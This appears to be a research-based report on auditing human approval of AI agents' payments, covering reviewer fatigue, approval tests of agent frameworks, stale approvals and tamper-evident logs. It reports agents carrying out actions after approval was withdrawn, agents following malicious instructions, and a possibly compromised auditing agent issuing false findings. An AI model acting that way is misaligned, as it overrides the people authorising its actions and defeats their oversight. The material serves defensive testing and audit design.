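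Fatigue is still a plausible part of the explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. Anthropic found that users of its product approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users evidently do object when they see a whole plan.

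Experts did better in other fields, though not well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29. The rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to get larger.

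The pathology result is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Its strength varies, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field. A company can't assume that its accounts department would catch 13.6% of forged invoices, because the bias varies and these experiments involved code, videos and medical images. It has to measure how many its own reviewers catch.

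More time won't help if the screen omits information the approver needs to make the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. An approval screen has the same defect if it shows an invoice number but not that the supplier's account changed yesterday.

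A better display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An auditor should therefore not accept a reviewer's speed or confidence as evidence of understanding.

### Blaming the nearest person

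When an overloaded reviewer approves a wrong payment, she is the easiest person to identify. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame someone who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation.

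Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the tanks, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the trouble, but chose not to shut down the reactor. Newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to an account that leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what the operators could see and do.

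The law can reinforce the pattern because, as Porter and colleagues point out, the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) offers a way to measure the mismatch. If a strict procedure requires an operator to do whatever the automation indicates, she contributes nothing of her own and her causal responsibility is zero. By that measure, a manager instructed to approve whenever the risk agent has no objection did not contribute to the wrong payment, although she signed it.

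Before an auditor names the approver as the person at fault, four facts need to be established:

- what her screen showed when she approved
- how many minutes she had
- whether she could refuse or delay a payment without penalty
- who decided that she should handle 240 a day

If a manager lacked the time or information to understand the payments she approved, whoever set her workload has more to explain than she does. But she still bears some responsibility if she knew for months that she was approving payments unread and told nobody, because she hid a danger that the company could have removed.

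### Remedies and their costs

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that training reviewers or improving the agents cannot remove the vacuum, and that a company has to choose among three options, each with serious drawbacks. It can limit the rate of decisions, make people responsible for batches, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. If it chooses the last, it stops trying to find an individual who understood the decision. A company can combine these options with reviewing by risk and planting errors. The figures below are for one reviewer who can do 40 proper reviews a day.

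| Remedy | Applied to 240 payments a day | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | Agents submit 40 payments | 200 payments wait each day, or the company hires five more reviewers | Reviewers may still not use the time |
| Own batches | One person answers for all 240 and examines a random 40 | The company accepts some individual errors | A single wrong payment escapes the sample five times in six |
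| Review by risk | The reviewer sees only new accounts and large amounts, say 30 payments | Somebody has to write the rule and keep it up to date | The rule may class a dangerous payment as safe |
| Plant known errors | The company adds 20 false payments a month | Four hours of review, and safeguards against paying them | This measures review but adds no capacity |

**Limiting the rate** is the only one of the four that gives every payment a reviewer with enough time to understand it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load per reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This can cause long delays. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented human review had taken at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still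 about 73 in 2026. The company reduced its overall delays by sending fewer changes through such review.

**Owning batches** means answering for the process and its error rate, so the owner doesn't have to understand each payment. Checking a sample suits that purpose. If 12 of the 240 payments are wrong, a random sample of 40 will include at least one of them about 89% of the time, so she will probably notice a problem. But she is unlikely to find a single forgery, and if the supplier asks why the company accepted the new account, she may not be able to answer.

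**Reviewing by risk** saves attention for the payments that need it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 40, this reviewer would catch 60% of dangerous payments at the 60th review and 20% from the 80th onward. In the simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let through 57% of dangerous actions when the system sent her everything. When it sent her 64% of all actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including those she never saw. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people, and from actions that were deliberately hard to judge.

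In the same work, the language model that scored the risks could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one to a person, which is the main difficulty with this remedy. The company should therefore use a fixed rule to choose which payments a person reviews, such as any with a change of account, and not rely on the risk agent, which has learned to treat such changes as routine. Anthropic's automatic check is a widely used form of risk-based review, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

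**Planting known errors** shows whether any of the other remedies work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers known bad cases during normal work and comparing the results with what people find when they have enough time and resources. The difference shows how much the workload reduces detection. Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted payments, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The errors should also vary in difficulty, since a reviewer who notices an invoice for €1.8 million may miss one changed digit in an account number. The payment agent must be unable to make the planted payments, whatever the reviewer decides.

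A reviewer can catch a planted error by spotting one odd figure, without understanding the rest of the decision. The same study therefore proposes asking reviewers to reconstruct completed cases by explaining what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The auditor can compare the answers with the records, count the handovers between agents that the reviewer missed, and time the reconstruction. If the manager needs 12 minutes to explain a payment correctly but has only two in her schedule, she has the authority to approve it but not enough time to understand it.

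## Testing whether approvals and refusals take effect

A manager may recognise a forged invoice and reject it, but the bank may still pay it if the software ignores her answer. The software may also fail to pay an invoice she approved. An auditor can check for both faults before launch with a paired test, which runs the same case once with Approve and once with Reject and compares the resulting bank records.

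Deng and colleagues ran the broadest set of these tests in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, a November 2026 preprint. They tested language models, the frameworks that run agents and pause them for approval, and workflows that users had published online.

### What an approval and a refusal require

A decision creates two obligations, which the auditor has to measure separately.

- Refusal safety: an effect that a person has refused never occurs. A payment that the bank makes and later reverses still breaks this rule.
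- Authorisation completeness: every approved action takes place by a set deadline, as long as it is still approved and possible and its conditions still hold.

Measuring only completed approvals or only prevented refused effects is misleading. When Deng and colleagues ran a program that never acted, it prevented all 100 refused effects but completed none of the 100 approvals. A program that always acted completed every approval but also produced every refused effect.

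To keep track of unfinished work, they define the pending obligations at any moment as

P(τ) = A_latest(τ) \ done(τ)

Here τ is the record of the run so far, A_latest(τ) is the set of actions approved in the person's latest decision, and done(τ) is the set of actions the evidence shows to be complete. The backslash means "without". Suppose the manager approves invoices 1 and 2 and refuses invoice 3. Once the bank has paid invoice 1, P contains only invoice 2. If she then withdraws invoice 2 and approves invoice 4, P contains only invoice 4, and paying invoice 2 would now breach refusal safety.

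The formula uses only the latest decision, so each new decision has to repeat the earlier approvals that still apply. Otherwise, approving invoice 4 would remove invoice 2 from P, even if the manager still wanted both paid.

When an agent asks for approval a second time instead of acting, Deng and colleagues count the work as unfinished, then check why it asked. The agent has good reason to ask again if a price has changed, but not if it has forgotten the first answer.

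### Running a paired test

For the €18,400 supplier payment, the test could proceed as follows.

1. Connect the system to a test bank that records payments without moving money.
2. Set up the invoice, the supplier's details, the account balance and any earlier messages, and save a copy of this state.
3. Save the exact action that the agent proposes, including the amount and the account number.
4. Give the answer Approve, wait until the deadline, and read the test bank's records. They should contain one payment, with the approved amount and account.
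5. Restore the saved state, give the answer Reject, wait equally long, and read the records again. They should contain no payment.
6. If the payment is missing after Approve, restore the state and try to make it by hand. If that also fails, the case was impossible and should not count.

The auditor should ignore the agent's own report and the status on the screen, since either can be wrong about the bank. The two results have to be read together:

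| After Approve | After Reject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Not paid | The answer controlled the payment in this case |
| Paid | Paid | The system ignored the refusal |
| Not paid | Not paid | The system lost approved work, and its behaviour after Reject proves nothing |
| Not paid | Paid | The system may have swapped the answers |

The third row matters because an action can fail for reasons unrelated to the refusal. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested whether narrow permissions stop agents that have followed malicious instructions. Five small models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, of which 1,649 succeeded under broad permissions. The other 405 failed anyway, so counting them as blocked would have overstated the effect of narrow permissions.

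Hagverdiyev also explains that the proposed action has to stay fixed because a model may choose a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the next. A difference between the runs could then come from the model instead of the control under test. He therefore recorded each request once and replayed it under every set of permissions, restoring the same starting state each time.

How much the auditor holds constant depends on which part of the system is under test. The auditor replays the agent's calls unchanged to test the framework or workflow, but must let the model choose its own calls after the decision to test whether it makes the right ones. When a run fails, Deng and colleagues compare the decision, the agent's call, the framework's dispatch of that call and the final effect, in that order. The first mismatch shows where to start the repair.

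### Models that leave approved work unfinished

Deng and colleagues tested the models in a simulated online shop from τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks for agents. They wrote 100 cases they expected to be difficult, such as approval of only some items in an order, or approval followed by a long conversation about something else.

| Model | Approved cases completed | Cases with a refused effect |
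|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Most of the seven failures came from agents that lost track of what the person had already decided. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two orders and asked again about the second, although the customer had approved both. In another, it confused the address on an order with the address in the customer's profile. At least one failure is debatable, because the model stopped to tell the customer about a price difference, as a careful clerk might.

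A refusal may be easier to follow than an approval because the agent only has to leave something alone. To carry out an approval, the agent has to remember the exact object and any other approved work until everything is finished. In a further 3,300 runs with approvals only, the models completed 3,232, or 97.9%.

In some of these runs, the prompt included a list of approved and completed actions. With the list, each model completed all 150 runs. Without it, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 142 of 150 on the same 30 tasks. The list is easy to try, but the difference could be due to chance, since the runs repeat the same few tasks.

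### What zero failures in 100 cases can show

The true failure rate can be above zero even if a test of 100 cases finds no failures. Deng and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a range of plausible rates from a sample. If a test of n cases finds no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96. For 100 cases that is 3.84 / 103.84, or about 3.7%. If a company's managers refuse 1,000 payments a year, a 3.7% failure rate would mean that 37 of those payments went through anyway.

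To bring the upper end down to 1%, the auditor needs about 380 different cases without a failure. To reach 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,840. Running the same 100 cases four times does not give the same assurance. The auditor also cannot pool the three models' results into 0 failures in 300 and claim an upper end of 1.3%, because all three models faced the same cases.

The formula also holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet. The 100 shop cases involve 50 customers and no bank transfers, so 3.7% is not an upper limit for a payment system. Some statistical methods hide this problem. Hagverdiyev calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling his own results, so where every result was zero, the interval ran from zero to zero. He warns that this is "not certainty about unseen tasks".

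### Frameworks that lose an approved task

A framework must not lose a task that is waiting for a person's approval. CrewAI, a framework in which developers write agents' work as a series of steps, lets a step pause for approval. It then saves the state and restores it when the answer arrives, according to CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows*.

Deng and colleagues found a fault in how CrewAI 1.15.37 performs this restoration. Suppose the payment step needs both a check of the bank details and the manager's approval. The check finishes, and the manager's branch pauses. When she approves, CrewAI restores the invoice, the finished check and her answer. But it has lost the information that the payment step was still waiting for her branch, so it never schedules the payment. The records contain a valid approval and no error.

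CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved effects in these tests. The fault appears when the pause falls where parallel branches meet or where the flow chooses a route, so the 50% failure rate probably depends on how many test configurations had such a pause. The runs came from only 42 proposals involving 20 customers. None of the 672 refused effects occurred, but this is weak evidence that refusals work in the configurations that lost approved effects, since nothing would have happened there whatever the answer.

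Deng and colleagues then changed a copy of CrewAI's code so that it restored the missing information and handled the waiting branches. The repaired copy completed all 672 approvals, which is strong evidence that the fault was in restoration. They made both changes together, so the result does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost approvals for a different reason. In each of three shop tasks, an agent proposed two cancellations and the person approved both. ADK 2.14.0 carried out both when the approvals arrived one after the other or as separate parallel replies. When they arrived combined in one reply, it carried out only one in all three tasks. The result was the same with proposals from each of the three models. In the supplier payment example, if a manager ticks two invoices and presses Approve once, only one might be paid.

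Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* labels the feature experimental and tells developers to include the original request's identifier in each reply. Identifiers are needed to match replies to requests, but the framework must also act on every identifier it receives. Three tasks are enough to demonstrate this fault, though they don't measure how often users combine their replies.

Pausing for approval does not inherently cause the faults. Deng and colleagues replayed saved proposals through two other frameworks, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the valid control runs completed correctly.

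### Workflows that ignore the answer

n8n is a tool for building automations by connecting steps in a diagram. Deng and colleagues started from 5,606 public n8n workflows and selected 100 whose approval paths they could interpret. They excluded 33 that did not run to an end, two that did not produce the effect even after Approve, and six in which the two answers did not govern a comparable effect.

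Of the 59 that remained, four carried out the protected action even when the answer was Reject. Three never checked the answer, so one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video and one published a social media post. The fourth had a separate path for refusals, but a step on that path set the status to "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

All four workflows have an approval step and wait for a reply, so they would pass a check that only looks for the step. The 6.8% rate (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%) comes from selected public workflows, some of which may never have run in a business.

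The mistake is easy to make because many tools only record the answer and leave the builder to act on it. Automation Anywhere's *wait for approval* describes a step that sets a variable to true or false, which later steps can use to choose a branch. If no later step uses the variable, the workflow continues after either answer. UiPath's *Add human approval to a workflow* recommends trying both the Approve and the Reject branch.

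The display can also make a refusal look as if it failed when it took effect. In *Human in the loop approval not working as expected*, a thread on the forum of the automation service Zapier, AbnerC (2026) reported that a workflow took the approved path after a refusal. Zapier's support team later found that the run had ended as rejected. Checking the affected system would have settled the matter sooner.

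Free-text answers add another risk. CrewAI can use a language model to convert a reviewer's comment into an outcome such as "approved" or "rejected", so an auditor should test ambiguous replies, for example "fine, except for the account number". The auditor should also test what happens when a reviewer presses Enter without typing. CrewAI advises developers to set a default outcome for this case. Most of its examples default to revision or rejection, but one defaults to "approved", and a developer could copy that setting into a payment system without noticing.

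### Approvals that go stale

An approval that is valid when a manager gives it can become invalid before the bank pays. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers in the framework Agno 3.1.12. In one group of runs, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance enough that the transfer would use up the reserve. Agno still made the transfer in all four approved runs with each model.

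In a second group, the person sent a new message withdrawing one transfer and approving another. Agno stored the first approval with the pending action and carried out that action before it processed the message. This happened again in all four runs that had begun with an approval. A manager who types "stop, pay the other invoice" may therefore be too late even if the first payment has not started.

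Similar faults have occurred in products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security advisories for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. The vendors have since fixed all the reported faults. In five cases, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it. For instance, OpenClaw let a user approve a script and then ran it after somebody had rewritten the contents. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, Cursor displayed a command without some of its arguments. The collection contains only reported failures, so it can't be used to estimate how common either fault is.

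He proposes checking the approval again at the moment of the effect. For the supplier payment, the check has five parts:

- the manager's approval is still in force and covers this exact payment
- the facts it relied on, such as the supplier's account number, have not changed
- any earlier steps it depends on are complete
- the amount and account in the bank instruction match the approved ones
- nobody has cancelled this run of the workflow

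All five answers must concern the same approval. Suppose one manager approves payment under version 7 of the supplier's record. The record changes to version 8, and a second manager approves payment under that version but then withdraws her approval. If a program checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version, both checks will pass, although no valid approval covers version 8.

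The check and the payment also have to be one indivisible operation, or the approval could lapse between them. This is difficult when the approvals and the money are in different systems. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system issue a permit that works once and expires soon. The drawback is a short period in which withdrawing the approval has no effect. If permits last a minute, a manager who changes her mind during that minute may be too late to stop the payment.

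Relying on the agent to notice a change is much less safe. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks that allowed a change only while its approval and conditions remained valid, then altered the approval or a condition during the task. Each model faced 36 such cases with no signal, 36 with a notice, and 36 with a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many cases each model completed without authority. The Claude Fable 5 figures exclude runs that the provider refused.

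| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

With no signal, the models could not detect some changes, so those failures are not evidence of carelessness. But all five models also missed changes they could have found by rereading the current state. The notice helped every model. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol greatly because it used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 cases, while most of the others seldom did. A company should therefore notify the agent when an approval changes, and still put the check in the system that makes the payment.

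With the check in place, no unauthorised effects occurred. This result follows from the design, since the check and the scoring applied the same rule, and the test would not reveal a condition that the company forgot to include. Ordinary task scores cannot replace this kind of test. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent acted in three τ-bench tasks, and four of the models completed all three anyway. The official scoring program gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

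### Replies from maintainers and independent tests

Neither CrewAI nor Google appears to have responded publicly to Deng and colleagues' findings. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, lists no fix up to 24 November that clearly matches the lost step. The closest is in version 1.15.41, which keeps the output of earlier steps when a flow resumes after human feedback. The fault was in scheduling, not stored output, so this change may not repair it. CrewAI had earlier listed a fix for "multiple bugs" in its human approval system. Google has released newer versions of ADK, including 2.15.1, so a company should test the version it uses.

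No independent team seems to have repeated the CrewAI, ADK or n8n tests. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands coding framework also run approved actions without rereading the approval, which supports the finding about stale approvals. Hagverdiyev's experiment uses a similar method but compares permissions, not Approve and Reject. User reports are weaker evidence. In *Human in the Loop Workflows*, a user of the Mastra framework describes resumed steps losing data that was still in the database, but Mastra passed Deng and colleagues' tests.

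These figures do not measure how often deployed systems fail. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults, ran a few tasks many times, and tested particular software versions. Their paper is also a preprint. Its strongest results are the faults that another team could reproduce from a description, such as the approval lost in a combined reply.

### Choosing further test runs

Testing one Approve and one Reject would have exposed the faults in the four n8n workflows but not those in ADK or Agno, which appear only in runs that combine decisions, interrupt the process or change something before execution. CrewAI recommends that developers make the code that resumes a run safe to call more than once, which an auditor can check by sending the same approval twice.

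| Additional run | Correct result in the test bank | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Approve two payments in one reply | Two payments | The framework merges the replies |
| Approve one payment and refuse another in one reply | Only the approved payment | The framework applies an answer to the wrong request |
| Pause while parallel steps are unfinished, restart, then approve | One payment | The framework forgets the pending task |
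| Approve, then change the supplier's account | No payment until somebody approves the new account | The approval outlives its conditions |
| Approve, then withdraw the approval | No payment | The pending action ignores the withdrawal |
| Give no answer | No payment, and a request to the deputy after the deadline | Silence counts as approval |
| Send the same approval twice | One payment | The system repeats the action |

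The company should automate these runs and repeat them after every change to the model, the framework or the workflow. CrewAI released at least seven versions between 8 and 24 November 2026, so a test result from early November may not apply to the software in use at the end of the month.

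## Deciding what to record at each step

A paired test shows before launch whether an approval or refusal takes effect. After launch, an auditor has only the records the company chose to keep, so the company has to decide in advance what to store at each link of the decision chain.

### Fields for each link

Every entry needs the time, the decision's identifier and version, and the identifier of its parent decision. The decision identifier lets an auditor collect the entries for one payment from several systems. The version shows what an approval covered. If the account number changes, the proposal becomes version 2 and needs a new approval. The parent identifier links the payment to the wider instruction behind it, such as this week's payment run.

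| Link | Fields to record | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Requester, the party it acted for, the exact action, the facts it relied on | Who wanted the payment, and why |
| Authorisation | Approver, answer, the rule that gave the authority and its version, what the approver saw, expiry | Who allowed it, by what right and on what information |
| Delegation | Both parties, the recipient's owner, the limits, the earlier delegation, acceptance | How the task reached the agent that acted |
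| Execution | The exact instruction, every attempt, the bank's transaction number | What changed outside the company |
| Confirmed completion | The bank's record, the comparison with the approved action, who compared them | How the company knows that the payment is finished |

A single "owner" field can obscure who has to explain a loss. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a record format for agents' actions that has separate fields for the requester, the owner of the policy, the owner of the software that ran the action, the final authority and the approver. The policy's owner has to explain a payment that followed a bad rule, while the software's owner has to explain one made when the software ignored a good rule.

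Wang also requires a closing entry for actions that never happened. Without one, a payment the manager refused looks the same in the records as an approved payment the system lost. The format records whether the approval step could have stopped the action. In some systems the agent must wait for approval, while in others the record arrives only after the agent has acted.

The company should store what the approver saw when she gave her approval. If it rebuilds her screen later from the supplier's current details, the screen may show an account number she never saw.

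### A complete record for the supplier payment

In this version of the €18,400 payment, the manager refuses the first proposal because its account number differs from the one in the supplier's file. The planning agent corrects the number, and she approves the second proposal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and version | PAY-2107, version 2; version 1 refused at 09:40, wrong account |
| Parent decision | RUN-45: pay approved invoices of up to €20,000 this week |
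| Requester | Planning agent 3.2, for the accounts department |
| Owner | Maria Keller, head of accounts; deputy Paul Brandt |
| Proposed action | Pay €18,400.00 once to account ending 4471, for invoice 5531 |
| Checks | Risk agent: no objection; compared the amount and account with the purchase order |
| Authority used | Payment rules, version 12: the accounts manager may approve up to €20,000 |
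| Approver and answer | Ana Weber, accounts manager; approved on 3 November at 10:05, valid until 6 November at 17:00 |
| What the approver saw | Stored copy of the screen with the invoice, order, account and refused version; open for 11 minutes |
| Delegations | D-1, head of accounts to orchestrator; D-2, orchestrator to payment agent, under D-1; D-3, payment agent to the vendor's transfer agent, under D-2; each with its limits, owner and acceptance |
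| Exact instruction | Sent at 10:09: €18,400.00 to account ending 4471, reference PAY-2107 version 2 |
| Effect | Bank transaction 77-3048 on 3 November |
| Proof of completion | Bank statement of 4 November; the reconciliation agent matched amount, account and reference |
| Protection | On every entry, the hash of the previous entry and the signature of the system that wrote it |

The stored record would contain the full account number. Each system writes its own entry when its step happens, and the auditor uses the shared identifier to assemble the entries.

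Published formats cover only part of this list. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a minimal entry with an identifier, the type of event, the people or agents involved, the policy and its version, the time, a link to the previous entry, and signatures. Its sample approval entry includes most of what an auditor needs about the authorisation, but does not record who owns the decision.

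### Measuring whether the records are sufficient

Nian and colleagues start from the finding an auditor wants to reach, which has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part depends on one property of the records, and they call these properties dimensions of auditability.

Suppose the supplier payment involved ten actions relevant to the company's rules: a proposal, a risk check, a refusal, a corrected proposal, a second risk check, an approval, two delegations, the bank transfer and the reconciliation. The log omits the refusal and the delegation to the vendor. Its entries for the transfer and the reconciliation omit the amount and account.

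- Action recoverability concerns what happened and has two measures. The action coverage rate is ACR = |S_cov| / |S_rel|, where S_rel is the set of relevant actions and S_cov contains those with at least one recorded field. Here it is 8/10 = 0.8.
- Record fidelity is RF = (1/|S_cov|) × Σ |F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)| / |F_obs(s)|, summed over the actions s in S_cov. F_obs(s) contains the fields needed to reconstruct the action, and F̂(s) contains the fields that the records preserve. If every action needs five fields and two entries lack one, RF is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.95.
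- Lifecycle coverage concerns the context. LPC is the number of phases visible in the records divided by the number that occurred. Consecutive steps of the same kind form one phase, so this payment has nine, and only the refusal is invisible. LPC is 8/9, or 0.89.
- Policy checkability is SPDR = |{π ∈ Π : π(L) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|. Π is the set of rules, L is the record, and ⊥ means that the record cannot settle whether the company followed the rule. If two of five rules concern the amount and account paid, SPDR is 3/5 = 0.6.
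- Responsibility attribution is AC = |{s ∈ S_rel : |ρ̂(s)| = |ρ(s)|}| / |S_rel|. ρ(s) is the true chain from whoever carried out the action back to the original principal, and ρ̂(s) is the part that an auditor can recover. The two omitted actions have no recoverable chain, and the transfer's chain breaks at the vendor, so AC is 7/10 = 0.7.

The fifth dimension, evidence integrity, is a scale from 0 to 3 for how well the records resist alteration.

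A good score on one measure can hide a serious fault. Fidelity is 0.95 here, but an auditor cannot tell whether the money went to the approved account. Lifecycle coverage is also high, but the missing refusal could hide the fact that an agent resubmitted a payment until somebody approved it. Gap burden, a companion measure, adds up the length of the missing phases, since one long gap may hide more than several short ones.

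The measures need a list of actions from outside the log, because an auditor who counted only logged actions would calculate a coverage of 8/8. Brömme makes the same point about his ratio, C = M / N_expected, where N_expected is the number of required events and M is the number with a validated entry. If the company takes N_expected from the log itself, missing events are left out of both numbers. For payments, the bank's list supplies the expected number of transfers. For refusals, the approval system would need its own counter.

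A phase may also be missing from the record because it never took place. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends. They leave each organisation to set its own minimum acceptable scores and have no data on which values are high enough.

### How one missing field can make many rules undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove a simple proposition about missing fields. Suppose a rule requires certain fields, and one of them is absent from every entry that could help to decide the rule. The result is then "undecidable", however many entries the log contains. The proof takes three steps:

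1. A rule is decidable only if the relevant entries, taken together, contain every field it requires.
2. The missing field is in none of those entries, so it is not in the combined set either.
3. The combined set therefore lacks a required field, and the rule is undecidable.

If the log doesn't record which account received each payment, for example, nobody can use it to check that payments went to approved accounts, that no two suppliers shared an account, or that no money went to an employee, no matter how many entries the log has.

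The first step treats every listed field as essential to any verdict, which is too strict for some rules. Suppose a payment must have an approval and must not exceed €20,000. An entry for a €25,000 payment proves a violation even if the approval field is missing. When a field is missing, the auditor can never confirm that the payment complied with this rule, but may still be able to show that it broke the rule.

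The company should therefore write its rules first, list the fields each one requires, and then design the log. The proposition covers only rules that a program can check. A field can show that the manager opened the invoice, but not whether she used good judgement.

### How hash chains and signatures protect a log

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. A hash chain uses this property to make later changes visible:

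1. The program writes the entry in a fixed format, so that identical content always produces identical data.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates a hash of the whole new entry, which will go into the next one.
4. It signs the entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
5. At intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside service, which records when it arrived.

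To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the first entry. If somebody has changed the account number in the approval, the approval's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, but would also need the secret key to replace the signatures. Even if they had the key, the new chain would not match the hash that the outside service already holds.

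On Nian and colleagues' scale, logs at level 0 have no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds the hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. Signing an old log raises its level only from the date of signing, because somebody may have altered it before then.

None of this proves that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the planning agent copies a fraudster's account number from a forged invoice, the false number goes into a valid chain with a valid signature. Brömme also notes that a signature identifies the key that signed but doesn't show whether the signer had authority or understood the decision, and that an outside timestamp proves the data existed by a certain time but doesn't show when the event happened.

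A valid chain also does not prove that the log is complete. If the payment agent pays an invoice through a route that bypasses the logger, the chain has no gap because no entry was created. Only comparing the log with an independent source, such as the bank's list of transactions, can reveal the payment. Brömme recommends putting the logging system and its keys under different control from the agents whose work it records. The same applies to an agent that audits the log, since a compromised auditing agent can issue a false finding with a valid signature.

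### Speed and accuracy of a logging gate

A system can capture actions by sending every tool call through a gate that checks and records it before it runs. Nian and colleagues report results for one such gate, Aegis, which allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis signs and hash-chains its log entries, and it works with 14 agent frameworks.

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users are unlikely to notice. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a company with 240 payments a day would have about three wrongly stopped.

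The delay is the most useful of these results, although it comes from one set-up. The attack result is weaker because, by the Wilson formula, no failures in 48 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.4%, even if the chosen attacks resemble those a company will face. All the evidence in the paper comes from tools that members of the same team built, and they did not fully audit any deployed system.

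Aegis also recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full series of delegations behind the call, so an attribution gap could remain. To close that gap, the company would have to pass the parent identifiers along with the task, for instance in a delegation token.

Coverage is likely to be lower when a company uses several kinds of agent software. Wang tested his format on 96 simulated actions across four kinds of system and found only 51.6% of the entries expected from the software that ran the actions. He deliberately included systems that report only after the event. The benchmark is not public, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

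### Tying each execution to a decision

A complete log can show that a payment had no approval, but only after the money has gone. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a system that will not carry out an action without a signed permit from an earlier decision. For the supplier payment, it would work as follows:

1. The payment agent submits the instruction it wants to send.
2. A program rewrites the instruction in a standard form and calculates its hash.
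3. The program evaluates the instruction against a specific version of the payment rules and a hash of the current facts, such as the supplier's details.
4. The result is to permit, deny or defer. A deferred payment waits for a person.
5. The program adds the result to a hash-chained log, with the hash of the instruction, the version of the rules and the hash of the facts.
6. If the result is to permit, it signs a permit for that exact instruction.
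7. The component that holds the bank credentials pays only if the permit matches. A different account number gives a different hash, so the component rejects the instruction.

The log and the payment then refer to the same instruction, and an auditor can repeat the evaluation later with the same rules and facts. Fatmi's sample log entry would show that the system reached a decision, but it doesn't identify a requester, owner or approver. The company would have to add those details.

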